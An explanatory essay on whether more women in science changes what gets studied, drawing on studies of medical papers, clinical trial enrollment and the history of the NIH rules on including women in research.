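# Evidence from Other Sciences That Researcher Demographics Change What Gets Studied

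## What is being claimed, and what would count as evidence for it?

As more women became historians in the United States, new subfields grew, including women's and gender history, the history of the body and the history of consumption. *Diversifying history* (Risi, Nielsen and colleagues, 2022) examined US history dissertations from 1980 to 2015 and a set of general history journals from 1950 to 2015, and found that women did most of the work of building these subfields.

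Cases like this one support the general claim that a change in a field's composition causes a change in its research agenda. A field's composition is the share of its researchers who belong to each demographic group, such as a sex, race, nationality or class. Its research agenda is the set of questions to which it devotes its people and money, and one can measure it by counting the topics of papers, patents, grants or tests.

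Researchers' demographics can only affect what gets studied where some questions matter more to one group than to another. Londa Schiebinger, a historian of science at Stanford and a co-author of the history study, notes in Schiebinger (2026), *What Role Does Diversity Play in Successful Science*, that black holes have no sex or gender, so nobody would look for such an effect in theoretical physics. Even among historians, the interests of men and women overlapped a great deal, and the two groups wrote equally often about historiography, the history of Africa and organizations.

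### Two neighboring claims

Advocates of diversity in science often argue that mixed teams do better work. MSUToday (2022), Michigan State University's news service, reported on a study of mixed-gender research teams and quoted one commentator who thought it proved that diversity increases impact. The university's chief diversity officer said more mildly that the findings support and expand what people already knew from anecdote about the value of diverse teams. Impact and topic are different outcomes, since a mixed team can write a much-cited paper on the subject that everyone else is studying, and a field can change its subjects without its papers getting better. The mechanisms also differ. Schiebinger warns that a diverse team does not automatically become creative and needs careful management, whereas a woman who studies endometriosis changes the research agenda a little even if she works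 alone.

Other critics argue that researchers' identity or values bias their results. The psychoanalyst Roy Schafer argued in the 1970s that patriarchal and evolutionary values had significantly flawed Freud's ideas about girls and women (*Problems in Freud's Psychology of Women*, reprinted as Schafer, 2019). Schafer was disputing Freud's answer to a question that Freud did ask. The choice of questions in medicine could be lopsided even if every published result were accurate, since a drug trial in men may measure the drug's effect on men accurately and leave doctors ignorant of its effect on women. Other researchers can catch a biased result by repeating the work, but they have no work to repeat if nobody has asked the question.

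Sex and gender analysis means reporting or comparing results for female and male subjects, or studying social gender as a factor. It is a borderline case of a change in what gets studied. Schiebinger classes it as diversity of methods, separate from diversity of teams and diversity of questions. But a cardiologist who starts comparing women with men also adds a question to the study, whether the effect differs by sex, so the practice counts as part of the research agenda too.

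### How new members could change the topics

The simplest way researcher demographics could change what gets studied is through newcomers' own choices. People may study problems that affect people like themselves because they have met those problems or want to solve them. This tendency is own-group topic choice, and Koning, Samila and Ferguson (2021) looked for it in *Who do we invent for* by comparing the biomedical patents of women and men. The composition effect is the shift in the mix of topics that occurs as newcomers arrive if they like to study different things from incumbents (the researchers who were there before them), even if no individual changes his or her mind.

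Incumbents may also change their own topics after contact with newcomers, which is the exposure effect. Schafer, a male professor at Yale, is an example here too. Yale admitted its first women undergraduates in 1969, and the new students challenged him over Freud's views on women. His paper on the subject came out four years after the university turned coeducational. Truffa and Wong (2024), in *Undergraduate Gender Diversity and the Direction of Scientific Research*, use his case to illustrate how teaching can redirect a professor's research.

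Newcomers can also gain posts that let them set rules and budgets. The head of a funding agency, a journal editor or a member of a grants committee can change what thousands of other people study, so the effect may not be proportional to the newcomers' share of the field. Since 2016, for instance, the US National Institutes of Health has expected researchers to consider sex in the design, analysis and reporting of studies on humans and other vertebrates. Such a rule affects research by both men and women, whoever wrote it. This route is likely to be slow, because people usually reach such posts late in their careers.

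### Splitting a change into its parts

An invented example shows how much each route can contribute. Suppose women make up 10% of a field, 20% of women's papers and 10% of men's are on some topic T, and everyone writes the same number of papers. Women's papers on T then make up 2% of all papers (10% of 20%) and men's make up 9% (90% of 10%), so 11% of all papers are on T.

| | Women among researchers | Women's papers on T | Men's papers on T | All papers on T |
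|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10% | 20% | 10% | 11% |
| More women, same habits | 30% | 20% | 10% | 13% |
| More women, and men's habits change | 30% | 20% | 15% | 16.5% |

If women's share of the field rises from 10% to 30% and nobody changes habits, T's share of papers rises from 11% to 13%. This 2-point composition effect is the rise in women's share (20 points) multiplied by the gap between women's and men's rates of writing about T (10 points). If men's rate also rises from 10% to 15%, T's share reaches 16.5%. The additional 3.5 points come from men, who are still 70% of the field, writing more about T.

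Economists call this kind of accounting an Oaxaca-style decomposition, and its result depends on which habits are held fixed. The rise in women's share is worth 2 points if habits stay as they were at the start. With the new habits, women's lead over men is only 5 points, so the same rise would be worth 1 point. Using the starting habits fits the definition of a composition effect, but readers comparing two studies should check which convention each one used.

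A composition effect could be large when men almost never study a topic. If only 1% of men's papers were on T, the same influx of women would raise the topic's share of the field's papers from 2.9% to 6.7%, even if no one changed what they studied. When men already study a topic at a fair rate, a change in membership alone has little effect.

The remaining 3.5 points are not necessarily due to exposure. Men's average rate can rise because the same men changed their interests, because men with different interests joined the field, because a funder changed its rules, or because the whole country began to talk about T. Truffa and Wong note that the within-sex part of their own decomposition mixes the arrival of new men who were interested in gender with changes among the men already there. Separating these requires data that follow individual researchers over time.

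### Why incumbents may be slow to change

There is good reason to doubt that incumbents will change subject at all, because their work tends to have less impact when they do. In a 2025 *Nature* study of tens of millions of papers and patents, Ryan Hill and colleagues measured the impact of each new piece of work and its distance from the author's earlier work. They found that impact falls steeply the further a researcher moves, which they called the "pivot penalty". Kao and Reinstein (2025), in *Evaluation Summary and Metrics*, published an outside evaluation of an earlier version for The Unjournal, which organizes public reviews of research. The evaluator noted that the penalty held across different researchers, fields and measures of impact, but thought the study explored the benefits of pivoting too little. The evaluator also raised other possible explanations, such as the timing of rewards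 and changes in what journals prefer.

Researchers also have a professional incentive to stay in their specialty. *Scientific rewards for biomedical specialization are large and persistent* compares each researcher with himself or herself at other times and estimates that a rise of one standard deviation in specialization goes with about 25% more citations per paper. This gain shrinks over a career but does not turn negative at any career stage in the data. Truffa and Wong had expected a similar obstacle to changing topics at the universities they studied. The arrival of women students probably did not make papers about gender easier to publish or more likely to be cited, so professors had no obvious professional reason to respond.

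However, scientists do change topics, and *Increasing trend of scientists to switch between topics* (*Nature Communications*, 2019) reports that they do so more often than they used to. In roughly the first twelve years of a career, the most productive scientists switch less than average, while later on the most productive switch more. Part of the early pattern may be reverse causation, since people whose work is going badly have a reason to change topics, and the same may be true of some of the pivot penalty. The early- and later-career figures together suggest that established researchers are best able to take up a new subject. The size of the change probably matters too. A heart specialist who starts to analyze women separately has made a much smaller change than one who takes up endometriosis, and I expect researchers already in a field to make mostly small changes.

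If existing researchers do not change topics, the agenda changes only as fast as new researchers replace those who leave. Suppose that 4% of researchers leave the field each year, women and men at the same rate, and that half of their replacements are women. Women's share of the field would then take about 17 years to rise from 10% to 30%, and in the example above, topic T would gain two points over that time.

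### Rival explanations and the ladder of evidence

A field's membership and its topics can change together without the change in membership causing the change in topics. This can happen through selection, where the topic comes first. A student who already cares about the history of the family may choose a history degree because historians have begun to write about families, and a university that wants courses on gender may hire people who already study it. Selection also complicates forecasts, because the first women to enter a field dominated by men may differ from those who would enter later. A gap measured among the early entrants may not hold for a larger intake.

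A confounder is a third factor that changes both who is in the field and what it studies. In most of the cases about women, the obvious candidate is the women's movement, which opened careers to women and also made their lives a subject of public argument. Stanford News (2018) reported that Schiebinger's own research team was unsure whether diversity among researchers had produced the new directions in fields such as history, or whether larger social changes had produced both.

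Kinds of evidence differ in how many of these rival explanations they can exclude. Anecdote and history exclude the fewest. Schafer's story shows that exposure can change a professor's research, but people retell such stories because they fit the claim, and nobody collects the stories of professors who taught women for thirty years without changing their research.

Correlation is stronger evidence because it counts all the cases, including the ones that do not fit. The history study is evidence of this kind, and Schiebinger describes its result as a correlation between author gender and research agendas over time. It shows that women and men wrote about different things, but not whether this was due to people choosing topics about their own group, to selection, or to the influence of the times.

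Correlation with controls compares similar people, for example women and men of the same seniority, in the same subfield, in the same year. If a gap remains, those factors do not explain it. But controls only remove factors that somebody has measured, and these seldom include the interests a person had before joining the field. Asking scientists about their motives does not solve this problem very well. *Research topic choice* (Xiang, Romero and Teplitskiy, 2025), a literature review, lists the discrepancy between the motives scientists report and the choices they make among the things research has yet to explain.

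The strongest kind of evidence here is a natural experiment, an event that researchers did not arrange and that changes one factor for reasons unrelated to the outcome. The main example on this subject is the decision of many all-male US universities to admit women, which Truffa and Wong used. The historical record of why the event happened is part of the evidence, because the method works only if those reasons were unrelated to the outcome.

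### Difference-in-differences

Most natural experiments of this kind use a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose two universities both exclude women, then University A admits them and University B waits another ten years. Before the change, 3% of A's papers and 4% of B's are on topic T. Six years later, the figures are 8% and 6%. A's share has risen by 5 percentage points. B's has risen by 2 points without any women students, which is a reasonable guess at how much A's would have risen anyway. The estimated effect is the difference between the two increases, 3 points. A and B can start at different levels because the method compares only the changes.

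The guess about A relies on the parallel trends assumption, which is that the two universities would have changed by the same amount without the event. Nobody can observe this directly, so researchers check whether A and B were changing at a similar rate in the years before the event. If they were already diverging, the assumption is less plausible. Researchers also have to assume that nobody acted in anticipation of the event. The main danger in their own study, Truffa and Wong write, is that professors who were becoming interested in gender might have pressed administrators to admit women and begun their new projects at the same time. Interest in the topic would then have caused the change in membership, at least in part.

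When many universities make the change in different years, those that have not yet changed can serve as the comparison for those that have. This provides more evidence than comparing two universities, but the standard estimate can be wrong if the effect differs between early and late adopters, even when the trends are parallel. Careful studies now report alternative estimators that allow for such differences.

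The 3 points in the example combine the effects of new professors, old professors with new interests and anything else that came with women's admission. To isolate the exposure effect, a researcher has to follow the people who were at University A all along. The method also needs a comparison group that the event did not reach, like University B, and there is none when a national funder changes its rules for every university on the same day.

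## Do women study sex differences and women's health more than men do?

The largest samples for testing whether women and men study different things come from medicine. In these samples, women study sex differences and women's health more often than men do, usually by a modest margin. Nearly all of this evidence is correlational, though with controls, so it is stronger evidence that the gap exists than of what causes it.

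### Sex and gender analysis in 1.5 million papers

Nielsen, Andersen and colleagues (2017), in *One and a half million medical papers reveal a link*, compared how often women and men wrote papers containing sex and gender analysis. They took papers on diseases published from 2008 to 2015 in PubMed, the main public index of medical research, and matched them to Web of Science, a citation database that began recording authors' first names in 2008. This gave them 1,542,690 papers.

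The team inferred each author's gender from the first name using Gender API, a service that covers about 1.9 million names from 178 countries and estimates the probability that a name belongs to a woman in a given country. Laurence, for example, is usually a woman's name in France and a man's name in the United States. The team averaged these probabilities across each paper's authors. They also looked separately at the first author, who usually did most of the work, and the last author, who in medicine usually runs the group and takes the lead in choosing the question.

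Nielsen and colleagues found the papers with sex and gender analysis using GenderMed, a database at the Charité hospital in Berlin. An algorithm searches PubMed for candidates, and people check its choices. A paper qualifies if it describes or analyzes differences between the sexes or genders, but not if it only notes that there were none. The researchers read 500 of the entries and agreed with 488 of the classifications. GenderMed held only 3,394 of the 1.5 million papers, about one in 450, so it mostly captures papers in which sex or gender is a main subject.

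With controls, the odds that a paper contained sex and gender analysis were 1.66 times as high if the first author was a woman (95% credible interval 1.53 to 1.79) and 1.56 times as high if the last author was (1.44 to 1.68). The odds are the probability that a paper contained such analysis divided by the probability that it did not. Without controls, these odds ratios were 1.91 and 1.76. For the whole team, the odds ratio was 3.14 with controls, but this compares all-female teams with all-male teams, and most medical papers have mixed teams.

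Women were 49% of first authors on papers with sex and gender analysis and 40% on other papers. Among last authors, they were 35% and 27%. The model without controls implies that about 17 in 10,000 papers with male first authors contained such analysis, compared with about 32 in 10,000 with female first authors, a difference of only 0.15 percentage points. If women's share of first authors rose from 40% to 50% and men and women each kept including such analysis at the same rates, there would be 1.5 more such papers in every 10,000, an increase of about 7%.

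Nielsen and colleagues controlled for country, disease and research area by adding the average share of women among the authors in each to the model, along with the region of the world. One weakness of this method is that it treats two diseases with the same share of women authors as equivalent, even if sex analysis is routine in one and almost unknown in the other. The disease control was still a strong predictor, since women authors and sex analysis tend to appear in the same areas of medicine. Going from a disease with no women among its first authors to one with only women would multiply the odds of sex and gender analysis by about 6, compared with 1.66 for the author's own gender.

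### Reporting the sex of subjects in 11.5 million papers

*Factors affecting sex-related reporting* (Sugimoto, Ahn and colleagues, *The Lancet*, 2019) measured whether papers identify the sex of the people, animals or cells studied. It covered more than 11.5 million papers from 1980 to 2016 and counted a paper as reporting sex if it had at least one sex-related Medical Subject Heading, such as "Male", "Female" or "Pregnant Women". These headings are standard indexing terms from the US National Library of Medicine.

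In clinical medicine, the share of papers with such a heading rose from 59% in 1980 to 67% in 2016, and in public health it rose from 36% to 69%. Biomedical research, which includes much of the laboratory work on cells and animals, had reached only 31% by 2016. Among specialties, almost all papers on fertility (97%) and obstetrics and gynecology (96%) had a sex heading, but only 42% of immunology papers and 24% of pharmacy papers did.

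The team tested the headings by reading a sample of papers. Of 171 papers with a sex heading, 164 reported the sex of their subjects. But of the 57 with headings for both sexes, only 24 gave results for each sex separately. The headings therefore show who was in a study but not whether it compared women with men. Still, 24 in 57 is far higher than one in 450, which confirms how selective GenderMed is.

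The author analysis covers 2008 to 2016 because first names were not available for earlier papers. The percentages in the table below are calculated from the team's counts of about 2 million papers with more than one author. The odds ratios come from the team's model of 1.27 million of these papers, which controls for specialty, disease, country, continent, year and number of authors.

| First author | Last author | Papers reporting sex | Odds ratio, with controls |
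|---|---|---|---|
| Man | Man | 54.9% | 1 (reference) |
| Man | Woman | 55.1% | 1.06 |
| Woman | Man | 55.3% | 1.07 |
| Woman | Woman | 60.4% | 1.26 |

A rate of 60.4% is 5.5 percentage points, or about a tenth, higher than 54.9%. The odds ratio of 1.26 makes the increase look like 26% because odds ratios overstate differences in rates when an outcome is common.

Having one woman in a leading position made almost no difference. This is odd if women are simply more interested in the question, because a woman who ran the group and chose its topic should have had a visible effect even if a man was first author. Papers led by two women may come disproportionately from subfields where many women already work together. *Large language model-based evaluation of the impact of gender in medical research (2026)*, a dataset of authors' inferred genders in papers from 2015 to 2025, shows significant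 clustering of same-gender authors in every medical specialty it covers. Sugimoto and colleagues controlled for specialty, but they assigned specialties to whole journals, which is too coarse to distinguish subfields.

They also found that women in the leading positions were more likely to study female subjects or both sexes, not just to report their subjects' sex. This is the closest the two large studies come to measuring attention to women's health.

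Sugimoto and colleagues suggest that growing numbers of women authors may account for some of the change in reporting over time, but this could explain only a small part. Even if no woman had been a first or last author in 1980 and women's shares had then grown to the shares in the data behind the table, the gaps in the table imply that the share of papers reporting sex would have risen by less than 1 percentage point. The actual rise was 8 points in clinical medicine and 33 in public health, so most of it must have come from changes in what researchers of both sexes did or in the mix of studies.

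Career incentives are unlikely to have driven the rise. In 2016, papers that reported both sexes appeared in journals with impact factors about 0.5 lower, even after the team adjusted for specialty. But Nielsen and colleagues found that the rarer papers with sex and gender analysis appeared in journals with about the same median citation impact as other papers' journals.

### Why adjusting for disease leaves selection open

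A man and a woman may both be cardiologists who publish on heart attacks, but if she joined a laboratory that already studied heart attacks in women because that interested her, her papers will contain sex analysis and his may not. In a model that adjusts for disease, this difference would still appear as an effect of gender.

*Female researchers pay more attention to sex and gender in medicine* (Adams, 2017), Stanford's announcement of the study, reports that Nielsen's team thought women entering medicine may be drawn to areas where people already regard sex and gender as important. Nielsen thought the influence could run in both directions, so more attention to sex and gender might also bring more women into research.

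The gap would still be real if it came from selection, since women who choose such areas are choosing to study their own group. But the effect on the research agenda depends on what would have happened without them. If the laboratory would otherwise have hired a man to do the same work, hiring a woman changed who wrote the papers but not what they were about. If she started a line of work that nobody else would have started, she changed the agenda. The odds ratio is the same in both cases, so it can't be used to tell them apart.

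Adjusting for disease can also remove part of the effect that people want to measure. A woman who chooses to study breast cancer instead of lung cancer has changed what gets studied, but a comparison within diseases doesn't count that choice. The drop from 1.91 to 1.66 when Nielsen's team added their controls may therefore come partly from removing a confounder and partly from removing the effect itself.

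*Trends in Women's Leadership of Oncology Clinical Trials* covers 36,002 cancer trials registered from 1999 to 2019. Women led 45.4% of breast cancer trials and 39.5% of gynecologic cancer trials, but only 18.2% of prostate cancer trials. Personal relevance is probably not the only reason for this pattern, because women's share also varied among cancers that affect both sexes. They led 32.4% of sarcoma trials and 17.4% of trials on liver and bile duct cancers.

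### What first names miss

Nielsen and colleagues tested Gender API by looking up 500 authors on the web. Among those they could identify, 98 of the 105 whom the service had classed as women were women, and 225 of the 230 classed as men were men. If these errors are unrelated to an author's topic, they make the measured gap about 9% smaller than the true one and the published ratios slightly too low. But the team could identify only 353 of the 500 authors, and the names of authors who are hard to trace may also be hard to classify.

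Authors whose gender cannot be identified are a bigger problem than authors assigned the wrong gender. Some journals print only initials, and many names do not indicate gender, particularly after transliteration from Chinese. Sugimoto and colleagues could assign a gender to 72.4% of first authors and 76.0% of last authors, and had to drop more than a third of the papers from 2008 to 2016. The unassigned share was higher in Asian countries, whose papers were also more likely than North American papers to report sex. If the link between author gender and topic differs there, the overall figures could be too high or too low.

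The country setting can also mislead. Nielsen's team knew where an author worked but not where she came from, so a Frenchwoman called Laurence at an American university would count as a man. The 2026 dataset's creators argue that fixed lists of names don't work well across cultures, and they report better accuracy from combining the outputs of several language models. No method based on names can identify people who are neither men nor women. Names also don't show whether an author has had the disease being studied or cares about it, which are the kinds of motives that the theory of own-group topic choice is about.

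### Do trials led by women enroll more women?

A clinical trial needs enough women to compare them with men, so enrollment is a useful intermediate measure. Gupta, Jena and Sun (2025), in *Gender Diversity of Research Teams and Clinical Trial Enrollment*, used ClinicalTrials.gov, the US government's clinical trial registry, to study 10,708 adult trials that started enrolling after January 1, 2007 and finished before September 2021. Women led 3,153 of the trials as principal investigators.

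Women made up 54.1% of participants in trials led by women and 46.9% in trials led by men. The difference was almost unchanged after adjusting for disease and starting year, at 7.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval 6.7 to 7.9). Leaving out diseases that affect only one sex gave similar results, as did other ways of inferring gender. Among trials with several principal investigators, enrollment of women rose with women's involvement as leaders.

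This is the clearest gap between female and male researchers in the literature, but the evidence for it has the same weakness as the studies of papers. A trial of a blood pressure drug could recruit at a general clinic or at a menopause clinic, and a disease code would not distinguish them. The authors calculate that only an implausibly strong hidden confounder could explain the whole gap. They also excluded more than 20,000 of the 33,259 eligible trials because the registry named no principal investigator, and the remaining trials were smaller than average.

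Gupta and colleagues also looked at how a woman leader might affect enrollment. In a separate sample of 24,009 trials still recruiting, women were 73.6% of the coordinators and investigators listed at the trial sites when a woman was in charge and 35.7% when a man was. Patients may be more willing to join when a woman asks them, or the staff may try harder to recruit women. If the staff explain most of the gap in enrollment, women leaders change who takes part in research without necessarily asking a different question. Trials led by women were also less likely to exclude pregnant patients (48.2% against 53.0%).

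Women have long been scarce in heart disease trials, so the field has had more scrutiny than most. Spiering, van Ommen and colleagues (2024), in *Underrepresentation of women in cardiovascular disease clinical Trials*, found that masculine-sounding trial names did not put women off. But among the 148 drug trials, those with a woman as first or last author were 1.22 times as likely to enroll enough women (95% confidence interval 1.07 to 1.38), meaning that women's share of participants was at least 80% of their share of patients with the disease. The team looked up each researcher's gender by hand, so errors in inferring gender from names cannot explain the result. However, the result is based on few cases, since only 16 trials had a woman as first author and 10 had one as last author.

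*Consideration of sex/gender aspects in cardiovascular clinical trials* (Bley, Mathez and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,593 trials published from 2018 to 2024. Women were 41.3% of participants in trials with a woman as first or last author and 36.4% in the others. The share of women among a trial's authors had a correlation of 0.2 with how well its enrollment matched the patient population, so one explains about 4% of the variation in the other.

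### Have reporting rules closed the gap?

Funders and journals began pressing harder for sex reporting in the 2010s, and in 2016 a group of experts published the SAGER guidelines (Sex and Gender Equity in Research). If women reported sex more often than men only because nobody required it, the gap should have shrunk as the rules spread. A proper test would estimate the gap separately for the years before and after a rule, but the studies above pool their years. Comparing their odds ratios would not show whether the gap shrank either, because Nielsen's 1.66 is for papers with sex as a main subject and Sugimoto's 1.26 is for any mention of the subjects' sex.

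Bley and colleagues searched a sample of 632 trial reports for words about sex or gender in the table describing participants, the results, the analysis of outcomes and the discussion. The share of reports that mentioned sex or gender in at least three of these four places rose from 25.6% in 2018 to 50.6% in 2024. Reports with a woman as first or last author met this standard more often than those led by men (43.1% against 35.3%; odds ratio 1.4, confidence interval 1.02 to 1.94).

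A gap of about 8 points is too small for the increase in women authors to explain a rise of 25 points. Women's share of first authors rose from 32.4% to 43.8% over the period, and their share of last authors from 22.4% to 30.2%. Even if the share of trials with a woman in either position had risen by 20 points, that would have accounted for less than 2 points of the rise. Researchers' habits must have changed, probably those of men as well as women. Bley's team did not test whether the guidelines were the reason.

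The remaining gap was in the discussion sections, where 27.8% of the reports led by women and 16.0% of those led by men mentioned sex or gender. There was no relevant difference in the other three places. This is roughly what one would expect if journal rules matter. A journal can easily require a table that lists participants by sex, and 98.8% of the reports had one, which leaves almost no room for a gap. It is much harder to make authors think about what the numbers mean for women. Enrollment has improved less than reporting. Women's share of participants rose only slightly between 2018 and 2024, and Spiering's team found no improvement in trials published from 1992 to 2022.

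### What a small or null result would mean

If a future study found that women and men analyze sex equally often, the composition effect would be zero, but women could still have influenced the subject. Men may have taken up the practice after working with women, so that an exposure effect closed the gap. Or a rule, perhaps written with women's help, may have raised men to the level women had already reached. A comparison made in a single year cannot distinguish these histories from one in which women and men never differed.

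A null result would also apply only to the practice the study measured. Women and men could be equally likely to report the sex of their patients while women remained more likely to write papers about sex differences or to work on endometriosis. And if the study adjusted for disease, it would not detect any difference in which diseases researchers chose to study.

More than half of the papers in Sugimoto's sample already report sex, and the gap between women and men is only 5 points, so recruiting more women would hardly change the total. A rule requiring all researchers to report sex could raise it far more.

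## Who made women's health a research priority in the United States?

Since 1993, US law has required clinical studies funded by the National Institutes of Health (NIH) to include women. If women researchers won this rule, it is an example of newcomers using senior posts to redirect their field, but if politicians imposed it, the same change could have happened with very few women in medicine. Much of the published history comes from organizations that took part and have reason to see their role as decisive, so documents from the time are more reliable.

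### Protecting women from research

In its 1977 guidance *General Considerations for the Clinical Evaluation of Drugs*, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommended excluding "women of childbearing potential" from the earliest human studies of new drugs, which look for a safe dose. The term covered any premenopausal woman capable of becoming pregnant, including single women, women on the pill and women whose husbands had had vasectomies. These women could join later trials once researchers had evidence that the drug worked and was reasonably safe, and had finished certain reproduction studies in animals. The FDA allowed exceptions, such as for life-saving drugs.

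The advice was meant to protect fetuses. The Week's *Gender bias in medical research*, a recent press overview, traces it to the thalidomide disaster, in which a drug taken by pregnant women caused severe birth defects. Drug companies did not have to follow the advice, but according to Meek, in *“General Considerations for the Clinical Evaluation of Drugs” (1977)*, investigators took it as a reason to exclude all women from all drug trials.

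J. Richard Crout, who headed the FDA's Bureau of Drugs, and Marion Finkel, the associate director for new drug evaluation, signed the foreword. Finkel was a woman, and her part in the advice suggests that women in senior posts don't necessarily push research toward women. After thalidomide, regulators of either sex had an obvious reason to keep untested drugs away from fetuses.

Pressure to make women's health a research priority began outside medicine. The *Historical Timeline* from the NIH Office of Research on Women's Health starts with the women's health movement, which grew out of the civil rights and women's rights movements of the 1960s. In 1983 Edward Brandt, the assistant secretary for health, set up a Public Health Service task force on women's health and chose Ruth Kirschstein, a physician at NIH, to chair it. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, later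 wrote that the task force arose from the changing role of women in society. The women's movement is therefore a confounder in this history too.

Kirschstein's task force reported in 1985 that a lack of research had compromised the health information available to women. In *From Internal Guidelines to the Law*, Delores Parron, a National Institute of Mental Health official who took part, told Watanabe that researchers had mostly excluded women from studies of disorders that affect both sexes. In response, NIH announced a policy in October 1986 that urged grant applicants to consider including women, explain any decision to leave them out, and evaluate differences between the sexes.

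### The audit of 1990

Four years later, a House health subcommittee chaired by Henry Waxman asked the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, how NIH had carried out the policy. Mark Nadel of the GAO testified in *National Institutes of Health* (1990) that NIH had made little progress. It had taken almost three years to send its staff detailed instructions, and the booklet that most applicants used still did not mention the policy. The division that handled most applications told reviewers not to count the inclusion of women in the scientific score, which largely decided who got money, while the heart institute told its reviewers to count it. NIH's own laboratories had no policy on including women.

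Nadel's team read about 50 recent applications, most of them for studies of conditions that affect both sexes. About 20% did not specify the participants' sex, and more than a third listed both sexes without giving proportions. Some were for all-male studies but gave no reason for excluding women. Reviewers approved one all-male study related to coronary artery disease on the grounds that the disease mostly affects men, although it is also a serious problem in women.

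One example was a study of 22,000 male physicians, begun in 1981, which found that men who took an aspirin every other day had fewer heart attacks. Because the study included no women, doctors did not know whether regular aspirin would help women, harm them or have no effect. Officials told the GAO that including women would have raised the cost.

In August 1990 NIH began to require "a clear rationale" for leaving women out of a study, according to *A Timeline to Making Women's Health Mainstream*, a history by the Society for Women's Health Research, an advocacy group. The Scientist's *Notebook* noted that this was the fifth time in four years that NIH had told researchers to include women. In September Senator Barbara Mikulski and Representatives Connie Morella, Patricia Schroeder and Olympia Snowe, leaders of the Congressional Caucus for Women's Issues, met NIH officials to complain. The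 same day NIH's acting director, William Raub, founded the Office of Research on Women's Health, with Ruth Kirschstein as its acting head. Members of Congress introduced the Women's Health Equity Act, a package of 22 bills, according to On the Issues' *Goodbye To White Male Privilege*.

The makeup of American medicine hardly changed during 1990, but NIH went from neglecting its own policy to having a stricter rule and an office to oversee it.

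### From policy to law

In 1991 President George H. W. Bush appointed Bernadine Healy, a physician, as the first woman to direct NIH. NIH's *A Look Back at the IRP's History-Making Women* (2023) recounts that she launched the Women's Health Initiative, which investigates the causes of chronic disease in women after menopause. The Initiative is the best evidence in this history that a woman researcher in a senior post influenced what was studied. Healy used her budget to start new research on women, whereas the 1986 policy had only asked other people to add women to their own studies. But she took office the year after the audit, with Congress watching, and a male director might have done the same to show that NIH had responded. There is no comparable agency under a male director to test this.

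Congress turned the inclusion policy into law with the NIH Revitalization Act, which President Clinton signed on June 10, 1993. The Act requires NIH to ensure that each clinical research project it supports includes women, unless including them would be inappropriate for their health or the purpose of the study. Researchers must also design clinical trials so that they can validly analyze whether a treatment affects women differently. They cannot leave women out of a trial because of cost, the reason officials had given for the all-male aspirin study. SWHR (2024) claims that it helped write the Act. The FDA also withdrew its restriction on women in early trials in 1993, after another critical GAO report.

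The 2016 policy on sex as a biological variable extended the idea to animals. In 2014, Francis Collins, then NIH director, and Janine Clayton, the head of the Office of Research on Women's Health, had called in *Nature* for more attention to sex in animal and cell studies. Clayton's office then led the work on the policy. The timeline and the advocates' histories mention no audit or bill that forced NIH to act this time, so this step looks the most like researchers changing their own field.

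### Dividing the credit

Women doctors and scientists supplied much of the content of these policies. Kirschstein chaired the task force and set up the new office, and Vivian Pinn ran it for the next twenty years. By Parron's account, the inclusion guidelines began in her office. Florence Haseltine founded SWHR in 1990 to press for change from outside. Without their work, members of Congress would have had no task force report to quote in 1990 and no policy that NIH was visibly neglecting.

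The 1986 policy achieved little until Congress took it up. NIH took nearly three years to write instructions for its staff when only its own committees were asking, but about three months to tighten the rule and create an office once legislators were angry. Women led the pressure from Congress, but none of the caucus's four leaders was there as a medical researcher. In 1990, the presence of some women in Congress mattered more than the increase in women in medicine.

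Men made many of the formal decisions. Brandt appointed the task force, Waxman's subcommittee received the audit, Raub founded the office, one president appointed Healy and another signed the Act. Raub acted under direct pressure from the caucus, so his decision is weak evidence of what male officials would have done without it. Brandt's decision is harder to attribute to that pressure, because he appointed his task force seven years before the audit.

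It is reasonable to give women researchers most of the credit for drafting and administering the rules, and legislators and the movement behind them most of the credit for making them binding. The rules then applied to every researcher with an NIH grant, which is a different way of changing what gets studied than researchers choosing topics that concern their own group.

### Had researchers really left women out?

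The Society for Women's Health Research (SWHR) writes that before the 1990s women "were intentionally excluded from participating in most medical research". *From Protectionism to Access*, a paper on women's participation in clinical trials, calls the belief in systematic exclusion "highly controversial". Around 2000, Edward Bartlett and, separately, the clinical trials specialist Curtis Meinert and his colleagues questioned in published reviews whether trials had routinely left women out.

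In the 1990 audit, Nadel could not tell whether NIH's policy on including women had changed anything, because no central NIH office collected data on the sex of the people in its studies and there was no record of earlier studies to compare with. The review *Women's Participation in Clinical Research* makes the same point about NIH's records, and notes that the press concentrated on several large all-male trials, such as the physicians' study. The press also made the audit sound more conclusive than it was. The Los Angeles Times (1990) reported that women were "still largely excluded" from NIH-funded research despite a policy that required their presence. Nadel had found that NIH was not applying the policy, which urged researchers to include women but did not require it, and that many applicants did not say whom they would study.

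People who defend the premise have firm evidence on one point, early drug trials. The FDA had advised against enrolling fertile women in them. A few years after the agency changed its position, a check of some 4,000 recent trials found that about a quarter still excluded women of childbearing age only because they might become pregnant, according to *FDA Plans to Get Tough On Clinical Trials That Don’t Include Women* in Oncology News International.

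A skeptic can accept all this and still deny that women were missing from medical research as a whole. Early drug trials are small (the FDA described them as involving 20 to 80 people on the drug), and many women could join the larger, later trials. Some trials, such as those on pregnancy, enroll only women.

Counting participants across all trials can hide a shortage of women in the trials for one disease. Suppose 1,000 people take part in trials on pregnancy and breast cancer, nearly all of them women, and 1,000 take part in heart disease trials, of whom 100 are women. Women would make up about 55% of all participants but only 10% of those in the heart disease trials. The pregnancy trials would not help a cardiologist treat a woman's heart disease.

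The records therefore support a narrow version of the premise. Researchers kept fertile women out of early drug tests, ran some very large heart studies without women, and had little encouragement from NIH to compare the sexes. The records do not show that women were left out of "most medical research." If that broader claim is wrong, women researchers had less of a gap to notice and fill, and a smaller cause could explain the rise in research on women after 1990.

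### What changed after the Act

About half of the participants in NIH clinical trials are now women, according to the Office of Research on Women's Health. GAO's *Women's Health* (2000) credited NIH with significant progress on including women. Because there are no good data from before 1990, nobody can say how many percentage points the Act added. Women's share can also be well below half in particular fields, and it was around 40% in the recent heart disease trials that Bley and colleagues examined.

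Progress on analysis by sex was slower. The GAO's main criticism in 2000 was that NIH had to go beyond including women and make sure that researchers enrolled and analyzed participants in ways that could show whether a treatment worked differently in women and men. Published research also had this weakness. Fewer than half of the papers on both sexes that Sugimoto's team read gave separate results for each.

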